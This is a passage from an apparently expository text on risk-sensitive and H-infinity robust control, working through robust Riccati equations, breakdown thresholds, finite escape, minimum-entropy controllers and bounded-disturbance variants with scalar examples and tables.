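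$$\exp\left(\frac{\theta}{\varepsilon^2}\left[L(h) - \frac{\gamma^2}{2}\int_0^T|h|^2dt\right]\right).$$

When $\varepsilon$ is small, the largest exponent dominates the sum over all disturbances, so the average turns into a maximum. Costly disturbances become exponentially less likely as $\varepsilon$ shrinks, but the scaling also increases the weight on their costs exponentially, so they still affect the limit. With a fixed $\theta$, the noise would vanish and leave the ordinary deterministic problem.

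The limit is the upper value because the designer chooses $u$ before the next increment of noise arrives, just as the designer moves before the opponent in the game that defines the upper value. The earlier switch example shows this without taking a limit. Let $dx = \varepsilon u\,dw$ with $u = \pm1$, final cost $x(T)$ and risk sensitivity $1/\varepsilon^2$. However the designer sets the switch, $x(T)$ is Gaussian with mean $x$ and variance $\varepsilon^2(T-t)$. The criterion equals the mean plus $1/(2\varepsilon^2)$ times the variance, or $x + \tfrac12(T-t)$, which is the upper value of the deterministic game. The lower value is $x$.

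### The risk-sensitive controller among H-infinity controllers

Many stabilizing controllers usually satisfy a given bound on the H-infinity norm. *State-space formulae for all stabilizing controllers that satisfy an H_∞-norm bound* (1988) describes all of them, again using two Riccati equations. The exponential criterion selects one of these controllers, as its long-run form shows.

Fix a linear controller that stabilises the system, and let $G(j\omega)$ be the frequency response from the noise to the output $z$, where $\ell=\tfrac12|z|^2$. Over a long run, the components of $z$ at different frequencies are nearly independent Gaussian variables. For a single Gaussian variable $y$ with mean zero and variance $v$,

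$$E\,e^{\theta y^2/2} = (1-\theta v)^{-1/2}$$

if $\theta v<1$, and the average is infinite otherwise. Adding the logarithms over all frequencies gives

$$\lim_{T\to\infty}\frac{1}{\theta T}\log E\,e^{\theta L} = -\frac{1}{4\pi\theta}\int_{-\infty}^{\infty}\log\det\left(I - \theta\,G(j\omega)^*G(j\omega)\right)d\omega,$$

where the star marks the conjugate transpose. With one noise input and one output, the integrand, including the factor $-1/\theta$, is

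$$-\tfrac1\theta\log(1-\theta|G|^2) = |G|^2 + \tfrac\theta2|G|^4 + \cdots.$$

At $\theta=0$ only $|G|^2$ remains, and the integral is the average cost of LQG control. A larger $\theta$ gives more weight to frequencies at which the system amplifies noise strongly. If $|G|$ exceeds $1/\sqrt\theta = \gamma$ at any frequency, the criterion is infinite. A designer who minimises it must therefore keep the H-infinity norm at or below $\gamma$, although the problem is stated without a norm.

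Up to a constant factor, the integral is the *entropy* of the closed loop, which differs from the relative entropy of two models. Glover and Doyle (1988), in *Relations between H_∞ and risk sensitive controllers*, proved that the controller with the best entropy among those satisfying the norm bound is the steady-state risk-sensitive controller. They define entropy with the opposite sign and maximise it, but most later work minimises it, under the name *minimum-entropy H-infinity control*.

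In the one-dimensional example with $u=-8x$, $|G|^2 = 72/(49+\omega^2)$ and $\theta=5/8$. The integral is

$$-\frac{1}{4\pi\theta}\int_{-\infty}^{\infty}\log\frac{\omega^2+4}{\omega^2+49}\,d\omega = \frac{10\pi}{4\pi\cdot 5/8} = 4,$$

which agrees with the value found from the tilted model. The standard regulator has a norm of 1.63, above $\gamma = 1.26$, so its criterion is infinite even though its mean cost is the lowest possible.

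The criterion rises little as the controller approaches this boundary. Among controllers $u=-Kx$, its smallest value is 4, at $K=8$. As $K$ falls towards 6.88 the criterion rises only to 4.71, and for any smaller $K$ it is infinite. Zhang and colleagues show that such finite limits can occur in discrete-time linear problems generally. In the ordinary linear-quadratic problem, the criterion grows without limit at the edge of instability, which keeps the search away from it. Here, a reinforcement learning method that improves the controller in small steps might take a step that lowers the criterion but still crosses the boundary. Zhang and colleagues prove that two of their three search methods nevertheless preserve the norm bound at every step and converge to the best controller.

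## When the value function is quadratic

Every worked example of a robust controller so far has used a value function of the form $\tfrac12px^2$, which reduced the partial differential equation to an equation for the number $p$. Most control problems do not allow this reduction, but those that do share an algebraic property that one can check before solving anything. The equation for $p$ may still have no usable solution if $\theta$ or the final charge is too large or the horizon is too long.

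### The structural criterion

Fixing the gradient in the HJI equation at a vector $\lambda$ and letting both players optimise gives the *optimised Hamiltonian* $H(x,\lambda)$, the function used in the definition of a viscosity solution.

With white noise entering through a constant matrix $D$, the value function satisfies

$$-V_t = H(x,V_x) + \tfrac12\operatorname{tr}(DD^\top V_{xx}),$$

and in the deterministic game the last term is absent. Now suppose that $H$ is a quadratic form in $x$ and $\lambda$ together,

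$$H(x,\lambda) = \tfrac12x^\top Mx + \lambda^\top Fx - \tfrac12\lambda^\top S\lambda,$$

and insert the guess $V=\tfrac12x^\top P(t)x + c(t)$. Then $\lambda = Px$, so every term of $H$ becomes quadratic in $x$, while the trace again affects only $c$. Matching the two sides gives

$$-\dot P = M + F^\top P + PF - PSP, \qquad -\dot c = \tfrac12\operatorname{tr}(DD^\top P).$$

With constant $D$ and a quadratic final charge, the guess therefore works whenever the optimised Hamiltonian is a quadratic form in state and gradient. These assumptions secure it:

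- the dynamics are linear in the state, the control and the disturbance;
- the running cost and the final charge are quadratic;
- $D$ does not depend on the state or the control, though all the matrices may vary with time;
- the opponent pays a quadratic soft penalty, or the noise is Gaussian and the cost exponential;
- neither the inputs nor the state have limits.

If any of these conditions fails, $H$ usually gains a term that is not quadratic. For example, actuator limits make that term linear in $\lambda$ where the gradient is large.

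The class is slightly larger than the standard linear-quadratic problem. A target other than zero adds a linear term to $V$ and a constant offset to the control. If the cost contains products of state and control, a change of variable removes them, as Bernhard (2015), in *Linear Quadratic Zero-Sum Two-Person Differential Games*, shows: measure the control from a suitable linear function of the state. Products of $u$ and $h$ are harmless too. Qiu and Yong compute the Hamiltonian for this case, and with one state, dynamics $\dot x = ax+bu+dh$ and a cost containing $\tfrac12ru^2 + suh - \tfrac{\gamma^2}{2}h^2$, their formula gives the gradient term

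$$-\tfrac12\,\frac{\gamma^2b^2 + 2sbd - rd^2}{r\gamma^2+s^2}\,\lambda^2.$$

The product changes the coefficient but not the form. The formula also holds when $a$, $b$ and the weights depend on the state, but $H$ is then quadratic only in the gradient. This satisfies half of the criterion, which is not enough to make $V$ quadratic.

The criterion is sufficient but not necessary. For example, suppose $\dot x = -x^3+u$ and the running cost is $\tfrac12(x^2+u^2)+x^4$. The Hamiltonian is not a quadratic form because it contains $x^4-\lambda x^3$, but these terms cancel when $\lambda=x$, and $V=\tfrac12x^2$ solves the equation. If an opponent can also disturb $\dot x$ directly, then for $V=\tfrac12px^2$ the quartic terms still require $p=1$, but the quadratic terms require $p=1/\sqrt{1-\theta}$, so no $p$ satisfies both conditions when $\theta>0$.

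A step of dynamic programming takes the value function at one time and returns it at an earlier time. The problem becomes finite-dimensional if this step maps some family of functions with finitely many coefficients into itself, as it does with quadratic functions in the linear-quadratic problem. *Risk-Sensitive Stochastic Optimal Control on Positive Cones* (Al Ahdab and Leth, 2026) studies discrete-time problems in which the step turns linear functions of the state into linear functions plus a constant. One example is a system with nonnegative state variables and a cost linear in them. The linear-quadratic problem is another, because $x^\top Px = \operatorname{tr}(Pxx^\top)$ is linear in the matrix $xx^\top$. By taking this matrix as the state, the paper recovers the linear-quadratic problem with exponential cost.

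### The robust Riccati equation

In the standard linear-quadratic problem, $M=Q$, $F=A$ and $S = BR^{-1}B^\top-\theta DD^\top$, where the first term of $S$ comes from the designer and the second from the opponent. This gives the *robust Riccati equation*, the finite-horizon form of the one used in H-infinity control:

$$-\dot P = A^\top P + PA + Q - P\left(BR^{-1}B^\top - \theta DD^\top\right)P, \qquad P(T)=G,$$

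where $\tfrac12x^\top Gx$ is the final charge, with $G$ nonnegative definite. As before, the control is $u=-R^{-1}B^\top Px$ and the worst disturbance is $h=\theta D^\top Px$. The saving over a partial differential equation is enormous. A system with ten states needs 55 ordinary differential equations, one for each distinct entry of $P$, whereas a grid with a hundred points in each direction would hold $10^{20}$ values of $V$.

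When $\theta=0$, the quadratic term can only hold $P$ down, and a solution exists on every finite horizon. With $\theta>0$, $S$ may have negative eigenvalues, and in those directions the quadratic term drives $P$ up, the faster the larger $P$ already is. One can follow this with a pair of linear equations. Let the matrices $X$ and $Y$ satisfy

$$\dot X = AX - SY, \qquad \dot Y = -QX - A^\top Y, \qquad X(T)=I,\quad Y(T)=G.$$

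Then $P=YX^{-1}$, as one can check by differentiating. $X$ and $Y$ exist for all time, so $P$ can cease to exist only when $X$ becomes singular. Bernhard calls such a time a *conjugate point*.

### The discrete-time version

Digital controllers act at intervals, and much of the literature on risk-sensitive control uses the discrete-time model $x_{t+1}=Ax_t+Bu_t+Dh_t$. Suppose the value at the next step is $\tfrac12x^\top P_+x$, and write $z=Ax+Bu$ for the predicted next state. The opponent maximises

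$$\tfrac12(z+Dh)^\top P_+(z+Dh) - \tfrac{\gamma^2}{2}|h|^2.$$

The part of this that is quadratic in $h$ is $-\tfrac{\gamma^2}{2}h^\top(I-\theta D^\top P_+D)h$. If the matrix in brackets is positive definite, the maximum is $\tfrac12z^\top\tilde Pz$ with

$$\tilde P = P_+ + \theta P_+D\left(I-\theta D^\top P_+D\right)^{-1}D^\top P_+.$$

The designer then solves an ordinary linear-quadratic step with $\tilde P$ in place of $P_+$:

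$$P = Q + A^\top\tilde PA - A^\top\tilde PB\left(R+B^\top\tilde PB\right)^{-1}B^\top\tilde PA,$$

with the control $u = -(R+B^\top\tilde PB)^{-1}B^\top\tilde PAx$.

With one state and $D=1$, the opponent's reply turns $p_+$ into $p_+/(1-\theta p_+)$. If $p_+=4$, then $\theta=0.2$ makes the cost of the next state five times what the nominal model predicts. At $\theta=0.25$ that cost is infinite, because a larger disturbance raises the future cost at least as fast as it raises the penalty. In continuous time, the disturbance moves the state only infinitesimally in each step, so the condition $\theta p_+<1$ drops out and the only remaining danger is the growth of $P$ itself.

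Gaussian noise with an exponential cost gives the same $\tilde P$. *Risk Sensitive Utility* (2025), a set of lecture notes based on the work of Peter Whittle, explains this by a property of Gaussian integrals. Integrating the exponential of a quadratic function over $w$ gives the exponential of the function's maximum over $w$, times a factor that depends only on its curvature. Whittle called the imaginary opponent who picks the maximising $w$ the "phantom other". If $I-\theta D^\top P_+D$ has a negative eigenvalue, the integral diverges for every control. Whittle called this *neurotic breakdown*, since the designer fears the noise so much that no action helps.

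The notes illustrate this with a single step, in which a control $u$ moves an object from $x$ to $x-u+w$. With all weights and the noise variance equal to 1, the cost is $\tfrac12u^2+\tfrac12(x-u+w)^2$, and minimising the exponential criterion gives

$$u = \frac{x}{2-\theta}.$$

*Risk Sensitive Utility* places the breakdown at $\theta=2$, where this formula diverges, but the problem already breaks down at $\theta=1$. There the average of $e^{\theta(x-u+w)^2/2}$ is infinite even though the formula still gives $u=x$, so a finite feedback gain does not guarantee a finite cost. The threshold of 2 applies to a designer who sees $w$ before choosing $u$, which corresponds to the lower value of the game. Between 1 and 2 the lower value is finite and the upper value is infinite, so the order of moves matters here even though everything is quadratic.

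Stanford's lecture slides *Linear Exponential Quadratic Regulator* give figures for a chain of states in which only the last state has a terminal cost. Increasing $\theta$ from 0 to 1.25 raises the mean cost from 0.320 to 0.335 and lowers its standard deviation from 0.387 to 0.354. Increasing $\theta$ further to 2 raises the mean to 0.386 but lowers the standard deviation only to 0.348. The second increase adds more than three times as much to the mean as the first, but reduces the standard deviation by only about a fifth as much.

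The scale and sign of $\theta$ vary between authors, so formulas need care when compared. Some authors omit the factor of one half in the cost, so their formulas have $2\theta$ where those here have $\theta$. Al Ahdab and Leth point out that Whittle uses a negative $\theta$ for a cautious designer.

### Escape on a finite horizon

Consider the scalar system $\dot x = ax+u+h$ with $Q=R=1$. Its robust Riccati equation is

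$$-\dot p = 1 + 2ap - (1-\theta)p^2.$$

Take $a=0$, $\theta=2$ and no final charge. Then $-\dot p = 1+p^2$, and the solution that vanishes at time $T$ is

$$p(t) = \tan(T-t).$$

At the start of the horizon, $p$ is 1.56 for a horizon of length 1, 14.1 for 1.5, about 1,256 for 1.57, and infinite for $\pi/2\approx1.571$. Mathematicians call this *finite escape*. The worst disturbance is $2px$ and the control is $-px$, so the state grows by a factor of $1/\cos T$ over the horizon. As $T$ approaches $\pi/2$, the opponent can make the cost exceed the penalty by any amount. A longer horizon does not help the designer, because the opponent can always set the disturbance to zero for the remaining time and the running cost is never negative.

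The largest tolerable $\theta$ thus depends on the time horizon. With $a=0$ and $\theta>1$, the escape time is $\pi/(2\sqrt{\theta-1})$, so $\theta$ must be below 3.47 for a horizon of 1 and below 1.025 for a horizon of 10.

Qiu and Yong work out when a scalar equation of this kind has a solution on every finite horizon. With a final charge $\tfrac12gx^2$, their condition becomes

$$\theta \le 1+a^2 \qquad\text{and}\qquad (\theta-1)g + a \le \sqrt{a^2+1-\theta}.$$

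For $\theta<1$ both inequalities hold whenever $g\ge0$. For $\theta>1$ the final charge matters. Let $a=-1$, which makes the system stable without control, and let $\theta=1.5$. The right side of the Riccati equation is then zero at $p=0.586$ and at $p=3.414$. If $g$ is below 3.414, $p$ settles at 0.586 as the horizon grows. With $g=4$, $p$ instead rises and becomes infinite when the horizon reaches 1.25. The final charge for missing the target is then so large that the opponent gains by ignoring the running cost and putting all its effort into one large push.

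The designer in all these calculations uses feedback. A designer who fixes the whole input $u(t)$ in advance does worse, and Bernhard gives the exact condition. Such a game has a saddle point if and only if

$$-\dot P^\star = A^\top P^\star + P^\star A + Q + \theta P^\star DD^\top P^\star, \qquad P^\star(T)=G,$$

has a solution over the whole horizon. This is the robust Riccati equation without the designer's term. A fixed timetable cannot react to the disturbance, so changing the timetable does not alter how fast the cost grows with large disturbances. For $a=0$ and $\theta=2$ the escape then comes at a horizon of 1.11 instead of 1.57. The contrast is sharper at $\theta=\tfrac12$. With feedback, $p$ settles at 1.41 however long the system runs, whereas the timetable fails at a horizon of 2.22. In the nominal problem without noise the timetable and the feedback rule were equally good.

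A saddle point can still exist when there is a conjugate point. Bernhard describes a case in which $X$ is singular at an isolated moment but $YX^{-1}$ stays positive definite on both sides of it. The feedback gain goes to infinity at that moment, but the state moves so that the control stays finite, and the saddle point is preserved. He calls such a conjugate point *even* and notes that it is not generic, so a small change in the data would normally remove it. The scalar example has no even conjugate point, because the tangent is negative just beyond $\pi/2$.

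When each player in the deterministic game is penalized for its own input and both fix their inputs in advance, finite upper and lower values guarantee that a saddle point exists and that the Riccati equation has a solution (Sun 2020, *Two-Person Zero-Sum Stochastic Linear-Quadratic Differential Games*). This does not hold in general once the noise depends on the inputs. Sun constructs a scalar game in which the opponent controls the strength of the noise and the designer's input has no quadratic penalty of its own. The upper value is $x^2$ and the lower value is 0, so the game has no value even though both are finite and quadratic.

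### Breakdown on an infinite horizon

On an infinite horizon $P$ has to be constant, and the designer needs a nonnegative definite solution of the stationary equation for which $A-SP$ is stable. This means that the state returns to zero even when the opponent uses the worst disturbance. For the scalar system this *stabilising solution* is

$$p = \frac{a+\sqrt{a^2+1-\theta}}{1-\theta},$$

and with both players at their optimum the state decays at the rate $\sqrt{a^2+1-\theta}$. At $\theta=1$ and $a<0$ the formula reads $0/0$, and the equation gives $p=-1/(2a)$ directly.

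| System | $\theta$ | $p$ | Decay rate under the worst disturbance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unstable, $a=1$ | 0 | 2.41 | 1.41 |
| | 0.5 | 4.45 | 1.22 |
| | 0.9 | 20.5 | 1.05 |
| Stable, $a=-1$ | 0 | 0.41 | 1.41 |
| | 1 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| | 1.5 | 0.59 | 0.71 |
| | 2 | 1.00 | 0 |

For the unstable system, $p$ grows without limit as $\theta$ approaches 1, roughly as $2/(1-\theta)$, although the state still decays at a rate close to 1. For the stable system, $p$ stays finite at $\theta=1$. The solution breaks down at $\theta=2$, where $p$ is only 1, because the decay rate has fallen to zero. Above 2 the equation has no real solution.

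A dead actuator explains the first case. It corresponds to the model error $h=-u$, which cancels the control. The opponent's penalty for this error is $\tfrac{\gamma^2}{2}u^2$, and the designer's control cost is $\tfrac12u^2$. If $\gamma\le1$, that is $\theta\ge1$, the penalty is no larger than the control cost, so the opponent loses nothing by choosing this error. An unstable system without control has infinite cost, so no controller can keep the cost finite when $\theta\ge1$. The same holds for $a=0$, where the uncontrolled state stays put and its cost accumulates forever. A stable system returns to zero even with a dead actuator, so this error does not make its cost infinite.

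In the stable system the opponent has to do something else. Against the control $u=-Kx$, the disturbance $h=(1+K)x$ holds the state still. It costs the designer $\tfrac12(1+K^2)x^2$ per unit of time and the opponent $\tfrac{1}{2\theta}(1+K)^2x^2$. The opponent makes a profit at every moment if

$$\theta > \frac{(1+K)^2}{1+K^2}.$$

The right side is largest at $K=1$, where it equals 2. When $\theta>2$, the opponent can maintain a positive net payoff forever against any gain $K$, so the total is infinite. At $\theta=2$ with $K=1$, holding the state constant gives a net payoff of zero. The opponent can get arbitrarily close to the value $\tfrac12x^2$ by letting the state drift back to zero very slowly, but no disturbance attains it.

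The controller $u=-Kx$ has disturbance gain $\sqrt{1+K^2}/(K-a)$. For $a=-1$, the minimum is $1/\sqrt2$ at $K=1$, so a best controller exists and its feedback gain is moderate. For $a=1$, the disturbance gain stays above 1 for every stabilizing $K$ and approaches 1 only as $K$ goes to infinity. Getting arbitrarily close to the limit of robustness for an unstable system therefore requires unlimited control action, which no real actuator can supply.

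The risk-sensitive criterion also stayed finite up to its boundary, and Zhang and colleagues find the reason in the equation for the cost of a fixed controller. Without an opponent that equation is linear in $p$, and for $u=-Kx$ it gives $p=(1+K^2)/(2(K-a))$, which grows without limit as the loop approaches instability. With an opponent the equation is

$$0 = 1+K^2 - 2(K-a)p + \theta p^2.$$

A quadratic equation can lose its real roots while they are still finite. The two roots merge at $p=(K-a)/\theta$ and then disappear, so an engineer who monitors only the size of $P$ may see no sign of trouble. The decay rate under the worst disturbance is a warning sign in this case, and the size of $P$ is one in the unstable case, so it makes sense to monitor both.

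For discrete time, Zhang and colleagues use the *bounded real lemma* to turn the gain bound into conditions on matrices. For a given stabilising controller, the H-infinity norm is below $\gamma$ exactly when the Riccati equation for that controller has a stabilising solution $P\ge0$ with $I-\theta D^\top PD$ positive definite. Equivalently, some positive definite $P$ satisfies the corresponding strict inequality. They also show, where earlier work had assumed it, that for the long-run exponential criterion a controller that may use the whole history of states and actions does no better than a constant linear feedback, provided that an optimal controller exists.

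Above $\theta=1$, the stable scalar system has two positive solutions, such as 0.586 and 3.414 at $\theta=1.5$, and the smaller one is the value of the game. In general, Bernhard obtains the right solution as the limit of the finite-horizon $P$ as the horizon grows. In H-infinity problems, this is the smallest positive definite solution. Al Ahdab and Leth similarly find that, for their wider class, the smallest fixed point of the recursion gives the optimal long-run average cost and the stationary policy.

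Evangelos Mageirou proved in 1976 that the infinite-horizon game has the value given by $P$ if $Q$ and $P$ are positive definite, but that the feedback rule $h=\theta D^\top Px$ need not be a good strategy for the opponent. In the earlier example with $Q=8$ and $\theta=5/8$, the opponent's rule was $h=5x$. A designer who knows this can leave the control at zero, and the state then grows as $\dot x=6x$. The running cost is $4x^2$ and the opponent's penalty is $20x^2$, so the cost minus the penalty, which the designer wants to minimize, goes to minus infinity even though the state diverges. On a finite horizon, the charge for the final state rules out this tactic. The guarantee that matters to an engineer is the bound on the cost for every disturbance, which uses only the designer's rule and so does not depend on whether the opponent's rule is a good strategy.

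In all of these problems, breakdown begins at a single threshold value of $\theta$. The exponential criterion never decreases as $\theta$ rises, so if it is infinite for every controller at one $\theta$, it is also infinite for every controller at any larger $\theta$. A designer can find the threshold by bisection, solving the Riccati equation at each trial value.

### Randomised inputs

A controller sometimes adds random noise to its own commands to explore, to protect privacy, or to detect an intruder who feeds it old sensor recordings. To detect an intruder, the controller keeps the noise secret and checks whether the measurements respond to it, since replayed measurements do not. Adding more noise makes this check more reliable but makes the control worse.

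Noise in the input is noise in the dynamics, and a risk-sensitive designer reacts to noise in the dynamics. One would expect the optimal gain to change with every choice of the added noise. Jang (2026), in *On the Invariance of Risk-Sensitive LQR Gain Under Input Randomization*, proves that it stays the same if the cost counts the input that the system actually receives. Suppose the controller commands $\bar u$ and the system receives $u=\bar u+e$, where $e$ is Gaussian with mean zero and covariance $\Sigma$. After averaging over the process noise and completing the square, the discrete-time cost from state $x$ is, up to a constant,

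$$\tfrac12x^\top Px + \tfrac12(u+Kx)^\top\tilde H(u+Kx), \qquad \tilde H = R+B^\top\tilde PB,$$

where $u=-Kx$ is the optimal control without added noise. Now put $u=\bar u+e$. The second term depends on $\bar u+Kx+e$, and $e$ is symmetric about zero, so the exponential average is smallest at $\bar u=-Kx$. In the equivalent game the opponent chooses $e$, and its best choice is proportional to the designer's departure from $-Kx$. If the designer does not depart from it, the opponent leaves the input alone.

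The result depends on how the input enters the cost. Jang's numerical example has one step, $x_1=x_0+u+w$, with process noise of variance 0.1, unit weights and $\theta=0.4$ in the notation used here. The optimal gain is 0.510, whatever the variance of the added noise. If the cost includes only the commanded input $\bar u$, the gain rises, to 0.568 for added noise of variance 0.5. The same happens if the designer averages the input cost over $e$ before applying the exponential, as an earlier study did.

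The added noise does raise the cost, by

$$-\frac{1}{2\theta}\log\det(I-\theta\Sigma\tilde H)$$

per step, and it brings a breakdown condition of its own: $\Sigma^{-1}-\theta\tilde H$ must be positive definite. In the example this limits the variance to about 1.22. Jang proves that both breakdown conditions hold for every $\theta$ below a common threshold and fail above it. Someone choosing the noise level can therefore compute $P$ and the gain once and then compare noise levels by this formula.

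### Steering to a prescribed covariance

A designer may want the state to end with a given spread instead of paying a charge for its final position. Cherian, Isik and Halder (2026), in *Linear Exponential Quadratic Gaussian Covariance Steering*, study this problem in continuous time. The state starts as a Gaussian variable with covariance $\Sigma_0$ and must have covariance $\Sigma_1$ at time 1, and the designer minimises the exponential criterion for the running cost. Their controller is again linear, $u=-R^{-1}B^\top Px$, and $P$ satisfies the robust Riccati equation. But nothing fixes $P$ at the final time. The missing information comes from the equation for the covariance $\Sigma$ of the state,

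$$\dot\Sigma = (A-BR^{-1}B^\top P)\Sigma + \Sigma(A-BR^{-1}B^\top P)^\top + DD^\top,$$

which has to meet conditions at both ends.

The substitution $\Sigma^{-1}-P$ turns the covariance equation into a second Riccati equation, coupled to the first at the endpoints. Earlier work solved this pair in closed form for $\theta=0$ when noise enters through the same channels as the control. In that case, the unknown $P(0)$ satisfies a quadratic equation with two roots, one of which makes the solution diverge in finite time. For any other $\theta$, the second equation also contains the term $\theta PDD^\top P$, and the closed-form solution no longer applies. Cherian and colleagues prove that, for matching channels and $\theta$ close to zero, a solution exists and is unique near the known one. In a numerical example with a position, a velocity and a random force, they solve for $P(0)$ by Newton's method.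 As $\theta$ rises from $-1$ to 1, the spread of the state shrinks at the intermediate times they plot, while its initial and final values stay fixed.

Cherian and colleagues need to give more argument that this controller is optimal. Their equations for $P$ come from a problem with a terminal cost inside the exponential, chosen so that the final covariance is $\Sigma_1$. This is valid at $\theta=0$ because all controllers that reach $\Sigma_1$ have the same expected terminal cost, so adding it does not change their ranking. With an exponential criterion, the terminal cost multiplies the weight of each run, and two controllers with the same final covariance can differ in how the final position is correlated with the running cost. The best controller with the terminal cost may therefore not be the best without it. The standard linear-quadratic arguments they cite for this step cover the problem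 with the terminal cost.

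## Changes that destroy the quadratic form

The linear-quadratic game has a quadratic value function because its optimised Hamiltonian is a quadratic form in the state $x$ and the gradient $\lambda$. The opponent contributes the term $\tfrac\theta2|D^\top\lambda|^2$, which has this form because the penalty is quadratic and $D$ is constant. Other assumptions about the disturbance are often more realistic, but under many of them the problem no longer reduces to a Riccati equation.

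### A hard bound on the disturbance

An engineer may know the strongest gust an aircraft will meet and prefer to forbid anything stronger instead of putting a price on it. Suppose the opponent may choose any $h$ with $|h|\le k$ and pays nothing. The best choice points along $D^\top\lambda$ and has the full length $k$, so

$$\max_{|h|\le k}\lambda^\top Dh = k\,|D^\top\lambda|.$$

With $\lambda=Px$, this term doubles when $x$ doubles, while the other terms quadruple, so no matrix $P$ can satisfy the equation. The opponent also pushes at full strength even near the target, so the state never settles and the total cost over an infinite horizon is infinite.

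The one-step problem from the discussion of breakdown shows what happens to the control. An object moves from $x$ to $x-u+h$, at a cost of $\tfrac12u^2+\tfrac12(x-u+h)^2$. With a soft penalty the control is $u=x/(2-\theta)$. With a hard bound the opponent always adds $k$ to the distance from the target, so the designer minimises

$$\tfrac12u^2+\tfrac12\left(|x-u|+k\right)^2.$$

For $|x|\le k$ the solution is $u=x$, which aims exactly at the target. For $x>k$ it is $u=\tfrac12(x+k)$. The value is $\tfrac12(x^2+k^2)$ for $|x|\le k$ and $\tfrac14(|x|+k)^2$ for $|x|>k$. The ratio $u/x$ is 1 up to $x=k$, falls to 0.75 at $x=2k$ and 0.6 at $x=5k$, and approaches the nominal gain of $\tfrac12$ for large $x$, where a disturbance of size $k$ hardly matters.

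With a soft penalty, the designer would take the same actions if $\theta$ were $1$ in the inner region and $2k/(|x|+k)$ outside it. The hard bound thus acts like a soft penalty whose weight depends on the state. To see why, we can add $\tfrac{\gamma^2}{2}(k^2-|h|^2)$ to the cost. This term is nonnegative when the opponent respects the bound, so for every $\gamma$ the value of the soft-penalty game plus $\tfrac{\gamma^2}{2}k^2$ is an upper bound on the value of the hard-bound game. In the example, the lowest of these upper bounds equals the hard-bound value at every $x$, but the $\gamma$ that attains it varies with $x$.

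Mannini and Rawlings (2026), in *Disturbance Attenuation Regulator II*, prove the corresponding result for discrete-time linear systems over any finite horizon, provided the disturbance acts only in directions that the control can reach. Each time step has its own bound and therefore its own price. For given prices, a Riccati recursion gives a matrix, and the best prices minimise

$$\tfrac12x^\top\Pi(\gamma_0^2,\dots,\gamma_{N-1}^2)\,x + \tfrac12\sum_i\gamma_i^2k_i^2.$$

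The problem is convex, so a computer can solve it reliably, but the controller has to solve it again at every step because the state has changed. An explicit formula then gives the control. It looks like linear feedback, except that the gain depends on $x$ through the multipliers. For a constant bound, there is also a steady-state version in the form of a matrix inequality. In the reported tests, the time to solve it grew roughly with the cube of the number of states.

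The bound may instead apply to the disturbance's total energy over the whole horizon. Mannini and Rawlings (2026), in *Disturbance Attenuation Regulator I-A*, find that a single multiplier is then enough, because one constraint covers all the steps. In an ellipsoid around the target, the optimal multiplier stays at the lowest value for which the recursion is well defined, and the control is the linear H-infinity feedback. Outside the ellipsoid, the control is nonlinear. With one step, the total and per-step bounds coincide, and the ellipsoid is the interval $|x|\le k$ of the example. H-infinity theory usually assumes that the system starts at rest, so it misses the nonlinear region, which matters after a large disturbance or a change of target. Mannini and Rawlings consider the per-step bound more realistic, since an opponent limited only in total energy saves it for the most damaging moment,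 and real disturbances are not timed this way.

A penalty that rises steeply near the limit combines the two approaches. For a single disturbance, replace $\tfrac{\gamma^2}{2}h^2$ with $\gamma^2k\int_0^h\operatorname{artanh}(s/k)\,ds$. For small $h$ the two penalties are nearly equal, but the slope of the new one becomes infinite as $h$ approaches $k$. The worst disturbance and the opponent's term are then

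$$h^*=k\tanh\frac{D^\top\lambda}{\gamma^2k}, \qquad \gamma^2k^2\log\cosh\frac{D^\top\lambda}{\gamma^2k}.$$

The term is close to $\tfrac\theta2|D^\top\lambda|^2$ where $V$ is nearly flat and grows like $k|D^\top\lambda|$ where $V$ is steep. *Reinforcement Solver for H-infinity Filter with Bounded Noise* (2020) applies this hyperbolic-tangent form to the worst-case noise in an estimation problem and also obtains a non-quadratic HJI equation.

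Limits on the control $u$ have a similar effect on the designer's term and can also make the value infinite in part of the state space. In the system $\dot x=x+u+h$ with $|u|\le1$ and $|h|\le k<1$, once $|x|$ exceeds $1-k$, the opponent can make the state diverge whatever the controller does.

### A bound proportional to the state

A constant bound suits a gust better than a wrong coefficient, whose effect grows with the state. Hansen and Sargent (2022), in *Structured ambiguity and model misspecification*, point out that in some problems with unknown coefficients no bound independent of the state can cover the distortion. The natural replacement is $|h|\le|Ex|$, where the matrix $E$ sets how large the error can be in each state. The opponent's term becomes

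$$|Ex|\,|D^\top\lambda|.$$

With one state variable this is still quadratic. If $|h|\le\kappa|x|$, the worst disturbance is $h=\kappa x$, and the designer solves an ordinary regulator problem with $\kappa$ added to the coefficient of $x$. For $\dot x=x+u+h$ with running cost $\tfrac12(8x^2+u^2)$ and $\kappa=5$, this is the regulator for the distorted model met earlier, $u=-12.6x$, where the soft penalty gave $u=-8x$. Starting from $x=1$, the costs are:

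| True model error | Soft penalty, $u=-8x$ | Proportional bound, $u=-12.6x$ |
|---|---|---|
| $h=0$ | 2.57 | 3.60 |
| $h=2x$ | 3.60 | 4.35 |
| $h=5x$ | 9.00 | 6.32 |
| $h=6x$ | 18.00 | 7.44 |

The second controller is better only when the error is large. Its guarantee covers every error up to $5|x|$ with the single number 6.32.

With several states, the product of two lengths is usually not a quadratic form. Let $D$ and $E$ be identity matrices and let $P$ be diagonal with entries 1 and 3. The term is $|x|\,|Px|$, which equals 1 at $(1,0)$ and 3 at $(0,1)$, and does not change when either coordinate changes sign. A quadratic form with these properties would equal 4 at $(1,1)$, but the product equals $\sqrt{20}\approx4.47$. Doubling the state still quadruples the value, so the optimal control remains proportional to $x$ along each ray from the origin, but the gain varies with the direction.

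A bound on the size of the distortion is also hard to translate into relative entropy. Hansen and Sargent note that one distortion can be no larger than another at every state and still have higher relative entropy, because each model visits different states. Suppose the nominal model is $dx=-x\,dt+dw$. The distortions $h=-x/2$ and $h=x/2$ have the same size everywhere. The first keeps the state closer to zero, so it accumulates relative entropy at a rate of 0.042, compared with 0.125 for the second. Hansen and Sargent therefore restrict how relative entropy may evolve from moment to moment. This confines $h$ to a ball whose centre and radius depend on the state. In a linear model the centre contributes a quadratic term, but the radius reintroduces a product of the kind above.

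### A quadratic upper bound (guaranteed-cost control)

The designer can give up the exact value and keep the Riccati equation. For any positive number $\tau$, Young's inequality gives

$$|Ex|\,|D^\top\lambda| \;\le\; \frac{1}{2\tau}|Ex|^2+\frac\tau2|D^\top\lambda|^2.$$

Both terms on the right are quadratic. Putting them in place of the product leads to

$$0 = Q+\tfrac1\tau E^\top E + A^\top P+PA - P\left(BR^{-1}B^\top-\tau DD^\top\right)P,$$

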